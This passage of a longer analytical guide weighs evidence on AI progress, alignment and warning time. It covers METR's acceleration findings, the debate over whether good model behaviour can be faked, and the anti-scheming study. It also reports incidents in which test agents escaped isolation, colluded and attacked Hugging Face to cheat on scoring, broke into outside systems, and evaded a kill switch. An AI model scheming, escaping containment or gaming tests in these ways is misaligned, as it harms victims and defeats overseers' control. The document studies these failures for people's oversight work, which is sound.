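Evidence from inside Anthropic counts against a plateau. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and thought most of the current speed-up probably came from using AI to do the research.

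Outsiders have good reasons to doubt that progress has doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a sceptic of runaway AI progress who complained that the report "is missing too much". But even the lowest estimate, 1.1, means progress is slightly faster than before, so the figure isn't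 evidence of a plateau.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, reporting in August that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, with more than twofold also plausible. The public statement counts against the most dramatic forecasts of AI speeding up its own development, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown, since a company working 1.9 times as fast as before could truthfully have made it.

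Data on everyday research work give sceptics more support. In September, Naam (2026) interpreted OpenAI's figures for its agents' real research tasks as showing a flat horizon, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later estimated that the agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so some of the rise may not reflect better models.

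Ramez Naam, a science fiction author who writes about technology trends, then raised a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He calculated that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's real horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the forecasts he examined implied.

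Naam and OpenAI describe the same agents, which complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks but succeed four times out of five only on very short ones. How much this unreliability matters depends on the danger. A criminal who uses AI to look for security holes can tolerate many failures, whereas an AI system trying to escape control might be caught the first time it slipped. Naam's figures therefore give more reason to expect a delay in loss of control than a delay in misuse. They are also a good reason to distrust a date calculated by extending a benchmark trend, but they describe slow growth, so they don't refute the arrival premise over a ten-year planning period.

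Other people expect the growth itself to slow. The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that a long-running Stanford study of AI had concluded that scaling is hitting limits. One reason growth could slow is that reinforcement learning takes up a rising share of developers' computing budgets. While that share was small, developers could quickly multiply their spending on it. Once the share is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR, by contrast, found no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times and was not very confident in this conclusion.

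After METR's report, several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He added that a plan which fails if events take longer is not a good plan. This favours preparing with safeguards that would still be useful if they turned out to be several years early.

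### Should a breakthrough move the sceptics?

Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the release of GPT-5 had brought new readers to *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay arguing that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They wrote that people should not become more sympathetic to their view because a release was disappointing, or more doubtful of it because of news of a breakthrough.

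They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which happens slowly because people and institutions have to change how they work. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a plateau nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against the thesis. They also say the thesis is "almost tautological" to many readers and call it "a very weak claim".

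If an advocate of early preparation said that no model release, good or bad, should change anyone's mind, critics would call that view unfalsifiable. The same charge applies in part to Narayanan and Kapoor. If their thesis makes a plateau and a breakthrough equally likely, neither is evidence for or against it, and they were consistent in declining to count GPT-5 as support. A critic who cites their thesis cannot then cite each disappointing model as evidence for it. But the thesis also makes testable claims about how fast AI spreads through workplaces and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if hospitals, courts and large companies reorganised themselves around AI within two or three years.

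They have also predicted, more narrowly, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats both predictions as already failing. On forecasting, it cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, which is itself a forecast. On persuasion, it cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, won most of its debates with people. But people lose little by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction was about persuading them to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, as the reply says, but its evidence does not settle either one.

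In a footnote that goes further than the guide's passage about breakthroughs, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely "if RSI is achieved". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Evidence that RSI is getting closer should therefore make their thesis at least slightly less likely today. They believed that the field was nowhere near it. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against that belief, though METR also heard that AI mostly assists the company's researchers and does not yet work alone. A breakthrough that let AI carry out AI research unaided should make their readers doubt the thesis, even though an ordinary breakthrough need not.

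### What kind of plateau, and how long

An advocate could reasonably ignore a plateau on a single test, at a single company, or only in public models. Companies also use unreleased models internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the acceleration becomes visible only when one counts these internal models. If companies kept their best systems to themselves, public results could level off while the most advanced models kept improving. A plateau worth acting on would have to include unreleased models and show up in open-ended work as well as on automatically scored tests.

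To count as counter-evidence, a slowdown would also have to happen while developers kept adding computing power and researchers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies deliberately slow the improvement of their models so that safety research could catch up. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argued that most firms would lose little from this, since they have yet to make full use of the AI they have. A deliberate slowdown would give society more time, as a technical plateau would, but only while the companies kept to it. It would not be evidence that dangerous capabilities are hard to reach.

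METR's trend gives a rough guide to how long a slowdown must last to count as counter-evidence. With a doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year and fiftyfold in two. The trend predicts only one doubling in four months, so a flat stretch of that length could easily come from the timing of model releases or a change in the tests. A flat year would be hard to explain that way, and two flat years, with spending still rising, would mean that the trend had broken. Suppose an advocate gives two such years a 10 per cent chance if dangerous AI is close and a 50 per cent chance if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, so someone who began at even odds should end up about 17 per cent confident that it is close.

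Advocates can reply that a new method could end a plateau at any time, as reasoning models did after the scare of late 2024. That is true, but they need to say how often they expect such a method. If they expect one powerful enough to produce dangerous AI once a decade on average, the chance that it arrives during a five-year preparation is about 39 per cent, which still justifies a good deal of work. If they expect one every fifty years, the chance is under 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be particularly bad at finding new paradigms, which would be a reason to expect a lower rate. Both sides can examine the history of the field for evidence.

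Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that rapid progress with today's methods is weaker evidence that dangerous AI is near, since dangerous AI would depend on a method that nobody has yet invented. An advocate who cites METR's rising curve as a reason to hurry should therefore see less urgency if the curve flattens.

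## Easy alignment and good behaviour as counter-evidence

If developers kept finding alignment easy as their models grew more capable, the control premise (that powerful AI may be hard to align or contain) would become less likely, and the case for preparing early would weaken. Most people who use AI models already find them polite and helpful. Whether this good behaviour counts against the premise depends on how a misaligned model would have behaved in the same conversations.

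### The coworker's cookies

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to use good behaviour as evidence. Barnett and his two co-authors run Mechanize, which works on automating software engineering and hopes eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they stand to gain if people worry less about AI. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said this financial interest made it hard to read in good faith. Barnett answered that he had argued against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before he intended to start an AI company. Another reader pointed out that MIRI's income also depends on what its donors believe about AI. The financial interest is a good reason to check the essay's claims, and readers can check most of them.

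The essay starts from the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that if the claim is about today's training methods, evidence for it ought to show up in today's models. They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, not an example of hostile superintelligence, and say that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

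They think the book ignores the evidence that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations absent from its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this evidence little weight. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that developers train a model over and over until it says it is friendly, so the claim reveals little about what drives it. In the same way, a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one.

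Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning would cast suspicion on anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be planning to poison everyone. Without specific evidence against the coworker, nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously, even though one could say that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. Barnett and colleagues think claims about hidden motives in AI should also require specific evidence before anyone takes them seriously.

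The critics are right that being able to imagine a sinister motive is not evidence of one. But people trust a coworker who brings cookies because very few coworkers are poisoners, not because of the cookies. If one coworker in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners bring cookies as often as kind people do, the chance that this coworker is a poisoner is still one in a million. Nobody has a comparable record for highly capable AI systems, which, unlike the coworker, are trained to behave well. So the critics still need an argument for starting with a low probability of sinister motives in AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares need one for starting with a high probability.

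The critics base their argument for starting low on how training works. Evolution can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genome, which holds far less information than its brain and nothing it learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is closer than evolution is to how a person learns, and that upbringing is a good guide to values. For example, someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

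A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that developers may reach every parameter, but they do so through a simple measure of success, which they often choose by trial and error. S.K.'s point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, attacked the example about upbringing, arguing that many cultures have condemned extramarital sex without getting people to abstain. These replies weaken the case for starting with a low estimate of the risk, but they don't show that training produces alien motives. People have to look at trained models to learn how often training will go wrong, because they can't work that out from either analogy.

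### Human failures and alien ones

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people should look at how models behave, but they would look at edge cases. A model that wants to help and a model whose odd drives merely happen to make it helpful would both act well in ordinary conversations, but they should behave differently in edge cases. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six examples. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-propagating malware. Models from several companies chose to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots fed some users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their "alien drives" theory predicts this behaviour, and that it contrasts sharply with the view that AIs are easy to make nice.

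Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They say "human drives" explain the list better, and add that the failures are rare.

But the human-drives theory also explains the failures after they happened. People have done nearly everything bad that a language model could do in a conversation, so a theory that predicts human-like faults rules out very little. For the failures to support the theory, the critics would have to say in advance which failures a model with human drives will not show. Some existing observations might count against the theory. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions conversations between models that turn into strange gibberish, and bad prose by GPT-5 that other models rate as delightful. S.K. adds GPT-4o's fixation on spirals. Yudkowsky and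 Soares have a similar problem, because if blackmail and flattery count as alien, it is hard to think of a failure that wouldn't.

MIRI also deserves less credit for predicting the failures than some of its supporters give it. Duncan Sabien had cited deception and hacking as MIRI predictions that were coming true. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers had described the hacking before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Getting such a prediction right shows that MIRI understood a known problem, but it doesn't favour MIRI's theory over the views of others who knew about the problem.

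How alien an AI's drives are matters less than the amount of debate about it suggests. S.K. wrote that if AIs have the same drives as humans, aligning them could be no easier than preventing the Germans from endorsing Nazism. Other readers made the similar point that an ordinary, selfish person who became vastly more powerful than everybody else would be dangerous without being alien. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect powerful AI systems to have goals that bring them into conflict with people, because resources are scarce and because people plan to control AI.

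The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also doubts the alien premise. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he notes that developers first train their models on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of honesty and harm. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares some of their alarm. (He disclosed that he was about to start a job at Anthropic.)

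One defender of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that alien preferences are essential to Yudkowsky and Soares' case, and that anyone who drops them is making a different argument. That seems right. The control premise is only that alignment may be hard, so it doesn't depend on alien drives. But without them, the claim that alignment will almost certainly fail may not hold, and an advocate who argues from conflicting goals instead can't simply claim the same confidence as the book.

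### Before and after a model is powerful

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to discount good behaviour. Before some point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and after that point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it. S.K. applies this to the lack of plotting in today's models. No known model could live independently of people or take over, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by rebelling now. If so, hostile and friendly models would behave the same way, and the lack of plotting is not evidence of which kind today's models are.

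*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* goes further, arguing that the systems people should fear can plot in private about the real world and then act precisely on their plans. If language models look harmless, the post argues, that is because they are not systems of this kind. Anyone who accepts this also has to accept that a chatbot's behaviour is not evidence about superintelligence, whether the chatbot is friendly or blackmails someone, which makes the six edge cases irrelevant.

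Yudkowsky and Soares take a milder position, that language models are noisy evidence and their lessons may not carry over. They can therefore cite the edge cases, as long as good behaviour in those cases would have lowered their estimate of the danger. They have acknowledged one encouraging result. Researchers found that models they had trained to write flawed code also began declaring themselves Nazis, which suggests that a model's bad traits occur together. If good traits do too, developers might train one and get the others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* Yudkowsky and Soares call this "a positive update, albeit a minor one". They doubt that it matters for superintelligence, because a model's concept of goodness may differ from actual goodness, and a model may have the concept without acting on it. They don't say how much the result changed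 their estimate.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there will be a sharp line between the time before AI can take over the world and the time after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to shut down easily but not nearly powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can see problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered this argument with a story about enslaved dragons, which will roast their captors once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would help to tame them.

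If models go through a stage where they could get away with disobedience some of the time, their behaviour then will be much better evidence than their behaviour today, because a model that still obeys will have passed up a real opportunity. Advocates who dismiss today's good behaviour because today's models have nothing to gain from disobeying should expect behaviour to get worse as models gain more opportunities. If it doesn't, they should lower their estimate of the danger.

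### What a passed test is worth

A calculation shows how much the two sides' disagreement depends on faking. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose someone puts the chance that a new model is misaligned at 30 per cent, and an aligned model would pass a safety test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model can't hide its aims, it might pass only 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

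(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

If the model can detect the test and hide, it might pass 95 per cent of the time. With 0.95 in place of 0.20, the pass lowers the estimate by only one percentage point, to about 0.29.

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 97% |
| 50% | 18% | 96% |
| 80% | 26% | 90% |
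| 95% | 29% | 68% |

Good behaviour is therefore strong evidence of alignment when a misaligned model could not have faked it, and almost no evidence when it could. The last column shows why someone can consistently dismiss a pass and still take a failure seriously. Even when a misaligned model hides well, a failure raises the estimated probability of misalignment from 30 to 68 per cent, because aligned models are assumed to pass this test 99 per cent of the time. Critics who call a test contrived are in effect disputing that assumption and saying that aligned models fail it too.

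Repeating a test helps only if each result is independent of the last. If the results were independent, about 39 passes on the test that a misaligned model usually fakes would be as much evidence of alignment as one pass on the test it usually fails. But a model that hid its aims in one test would probably hide them in the next. The same applies to the millions of daily conversations that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu mention. They are good evidence that models rarely misbehave in ordinary use, but a misaligned model that was polite in one conversation would probably be polite in nearly all of them.

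### Signs that alignment is getting easier

Barnett and colleagues write that models became much more controllable and better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and patched it, without first discovering a general solution to alignment. *Alignment will happen by default* cites an experiment in which a model trading shares could act on inside information. The rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0 per cent when the model's instructions strongly discouraged this kind of behaviour, and rose to nearly 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. The post concludes that the model had been guessing what its users wanted and behaved once they made it clear. This is a good reason to check the model's instructions whenever a result is alarming, but it is less reassuring about situations that nobody thought to write an instruction for.

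The most striking result came in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, set AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The agents proposed training methods, tried each on a model for about half an hour and built on whatever scored best. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks did not count.

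For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them also appeared in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

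The comparison with people is weaker than those figures suggest. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct. But the improvement over the untrained models doesn't depend on the comparison with people. Most of the agents' target models had only two to four billion parameters and were probably too limited to fake good behaviour across several tests, so their passes are informative.

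The study also bears on preparation time, because the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For faults that researchers already know how to measure, *L* may be days, and a government could reasonably wait for clear evidence of them. Chen and colleagues distinguish these faults from alignment problems that are hard to supervise, where a mistaken human judge could let an automated researcher's errors through. The control premise depends mostly on the hard-to-supervise kind, because it concerns systems that may be more capable than the people checking them. In the study, improvements from training against a single test also did not carry over to other tests, so a developer who relied on one test could see an excellent score from a system that still had the fault.

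### Signs that it only looks easier

In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Taken alone, this is strong evidence that training works, but the trained model also mentioned more often, in its written reasoning, that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

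Some of the fall may therefore reflect evaluation awareness rather than better aims. Such awareness raises the chance that a misaligned model passes, which corresponds to a lower row of the table. It does not show that o3 had hostile aims to hide, since an employee with no such aims may also be more careful when the boss is watching. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against inferring the degree of misalignment from the rate of bad behaviour, for example by assuming that an AI which acts nice 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice.

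The researchers could study awareness only because o3 wrote out its reasoning in mostly readable words. They cautioned that this method will become less reliable as models' reasoning departs from standard English. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, a passed test will be harder to interpret, because nobody will be able to check whether the model thought it was being tested. S.K. cites the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which developers miss a model's misalignment because it no longer reasons in readable text. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but people can measure readability from one generation of models to the next.

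Real incidents have since shown that a misaligned model can pass safety tests without hiding its misalignment. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved without breaking the rules. The old checks may have missed the problem because they never put a model in that position. In that case, a misaligned model passes as easily as one that hides its misalignment, but the developer can fix this by writing a better test.

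The same report also contains evidence for the optimists' view. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and offered some evidence that better training was the cause. Internal tests can also catch problems before release. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But tests can still miss serious faults while a developer gets better at alignment, so a falling rate of known faults doesn't show how many unknown ones remain.

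### Observations that would separate the two

People who think alignment is easy and people who think it only looks easy both expect friendly chatbots, but they should disagree about the following observations.

| What to observe | If alignment is easy | If it only looks easy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when a model does not suspect a test | About the same as when it does | Clearly worse |
| Serious faults that appear only after release | Rarer with each generation | As common as before, or more so |
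| Fixes for known faults | Carry over to faults nobody trained against | Work only on faults that resemble the tests |
| Behaviour when a model could gain by disobeying | Stays good as the opportunities grow | Gets worse as the opportunities grow |

On the first of these, the Apollo and OpenAI result supports the view that alignment only looks easy, though one study of a few models is weak evidence. Anthropic's incidents support the same view for faults that appear after release, but showing a trend would take several generations of models. The automated researchers' fixes also worked on new tests and larger models, which supports the optimists, although the new tests were for the same faults. There is little evidence yet about models that could gain something substantial by disobeying.

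Researchers can also estimate how good their tests are. They can train a model to have a hidden fault, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and measure how often the auditors miss it. This gives an estimate for the first column in the calculation, which the value of every pass depends on. The estimate would be too optimistic if accidental faults are harder to find than planted ones, but it is better than a guess. If auditors caught nine in ten planted faults, even in the most capable models, advocates could no longer dismiss a clean audit by saying that the model might be hiding something.

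Few people have said in advance how such results would change their minds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is one who has. His *How will we update about scheming?* (2025) discusses what evidence would raise or lower his estimate of how likely AI systems are to secretly work against their developers. Yudkowsky and Soares have said to look at edge cases, but they have not named a result that would make them substantially less worried about superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues say the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking. By that standard, if a model in real use concealed a harmful aim from its developers, they should worry more about concealment in later models, but Barnett and colleagues have not said how much more.

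## Whether danger becomes visible in time

When advocates say that visible danger would come too late, they may mean a strong or a weak claim. In the strong version, the first clear sign that AI could cause a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself, or comes so soon before it that warning time (*W*) is close to zero. In the weak version, warnings come, but people notice them late, misread them or fail to act before the harm is done.

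The strong version predicts that developers and governments will have nothing very alarming to investigate before the disaster. The weak version predicts real failures that companies discover weeks afterwards, report even later and only partly repair. Andreessen's view, that engineers find risks by testing and then contain them, predicts small failures that people find quickly and don't repeat.

The weak version adds a third length of time to *W* and preparation time (*L*). Let *D* be the time people take, once the first clear evidence exists, to notice it, understand it and decide to act. Waiting for evidence fails when

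*D* + *L* > *W*.

Suppose the evidence appears six weeks before the harm and the safeguard takes one week to install. Waiting for the evidence works if somebody orders the safeguard within five weeks. If nobody reads the report of the evidence for six weeks, the harm happens even though the safeguard was quick to install.

### Many chances or one

People who expect gradual progress think there will be many warnings, and so many chances to correct a problem. If people have a chance *p* of catching it at each of *n* independent warnings, then

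chance of missing every warning = (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If people have a 30 per cent chance of catching each warning, they miss a single warning 70 per cent of the time but ten in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. This is why Barnett and colleagues find it reassuring that AI should pass through a long stage in which it is powerful but cannot take over.

The calculation depends on the warnings being independent. If a company missed the first warning because nobody was responsible for reading the alerts, it will probably miss the next for the same reason. The warnings also need to be far enough apart for people to respond. If AI systems took over AI research and made years of progress in weeks, ten warnings might arrive before anyone had responded to the first.

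Warnings can also stop suddenly even when progress is gradual. An agent that is almost good enough at hiding its activity gets caught, but a slightly better one does not, so a small gain in skill can leave observers with no sign of a problem. Someone can therefore accept that AI improves smoothly and still fear reaching a point after which correction is impossible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

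In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that many of the agents had impossible tasks, and that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

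Between 11 and 13 July the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists earlier signs going back to 20 April, when an agent first left a file of its own in a shared internal service. On 12 May an agent used that service to leave a message for others. By 26 May agents had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block it. An internal team saw some of this around the time it happened.

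On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents found another way onto the internet.

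Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it connected the two events. It made the connection, as Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had obtained and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

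These dates give rough values for *D* and *W* if the break-in counts as the harm. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI had 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and it took 55 days to stop the tests. Counting from the alert of 27 June, it had 14 days and took 23. Either way, it stopped the tests nine days after the break-in. Stopping them took less than a day once somebody decided to do it, so *L* was negligible for that safeguard and the delay was all in *D*.

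Better monitoring took longer to build. OpenAI expanded its monitoring system in the 37 days after it discovered its role in the attack, and says the version running by 26 August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the same speed, work begun on 26 May would have finished nine days before the break-in, and work begun on 27 June would have finished 23 days after it. These estimates make waiting look better than it was, because a company works faster after its software has attacked another company than after it finds an odd log entry. OpenAI also made the claim about its own system, in hindsight.

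The Hugging Face attack looks gradual or sudden depending on who was watching. OpenAI's records show it building up over 82 days. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that she had been "very wrong" about five things when she began, including the number of agents involved. So a gradual increase in danger gives people many chances to correct it only if somebody is measuring it.

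### Break-ins found in old records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start checking its own security tests two days later, on 23 July, and it stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by 24 July the company had found, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic and a contractor had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet while telling the models there was no connection.

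The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three in a day. It told the contractor and contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. One of the models had also put a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

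The longest delay between a company discovering a break-in and telling the victim was in Australia. Early on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

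ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between finding and reporting the incident to "validating and investigating the facts". The government was slow too. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

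| Incident | Company discovered it | Affected organisation learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | After 9 days | Within 5 days, by itself | After 5 days; OpenAI's role after 10 |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in, April | After 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days after discovery | 6 days after discovery |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Within 54 days | After 83 days | After about 14 weeks |

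Other cases also took time to become public. According to the Russian news report *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (CNews, 2026), OpenAI agents took over a German website for programmers in the spring and used it as a forum, but this became known only in September. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. These incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information.

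### What companies and governments did

The companies acted within hours or days once they understood what had happened. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the tests and blocked its research systems' outbound connections, and on 25 July it shut down the model behind most of the attack. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic temporarily halted some training, as the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records.

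Some of the changes were designed to shorten *D*. In August OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring behind those alerts used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

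On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this time a monitor, a second model that watches the first, caught it. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot linked the pause to this escape, while Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) emphasised that it came hours after the disclosure about the government websites.

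Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In November OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CNews noted that this leaves open how long the monitoring takes to spot a problem.

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem and responded before any customer could use the model, which is how people who expect gradual progress think things should go. But shelving a release removes only the danger from customers' use. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

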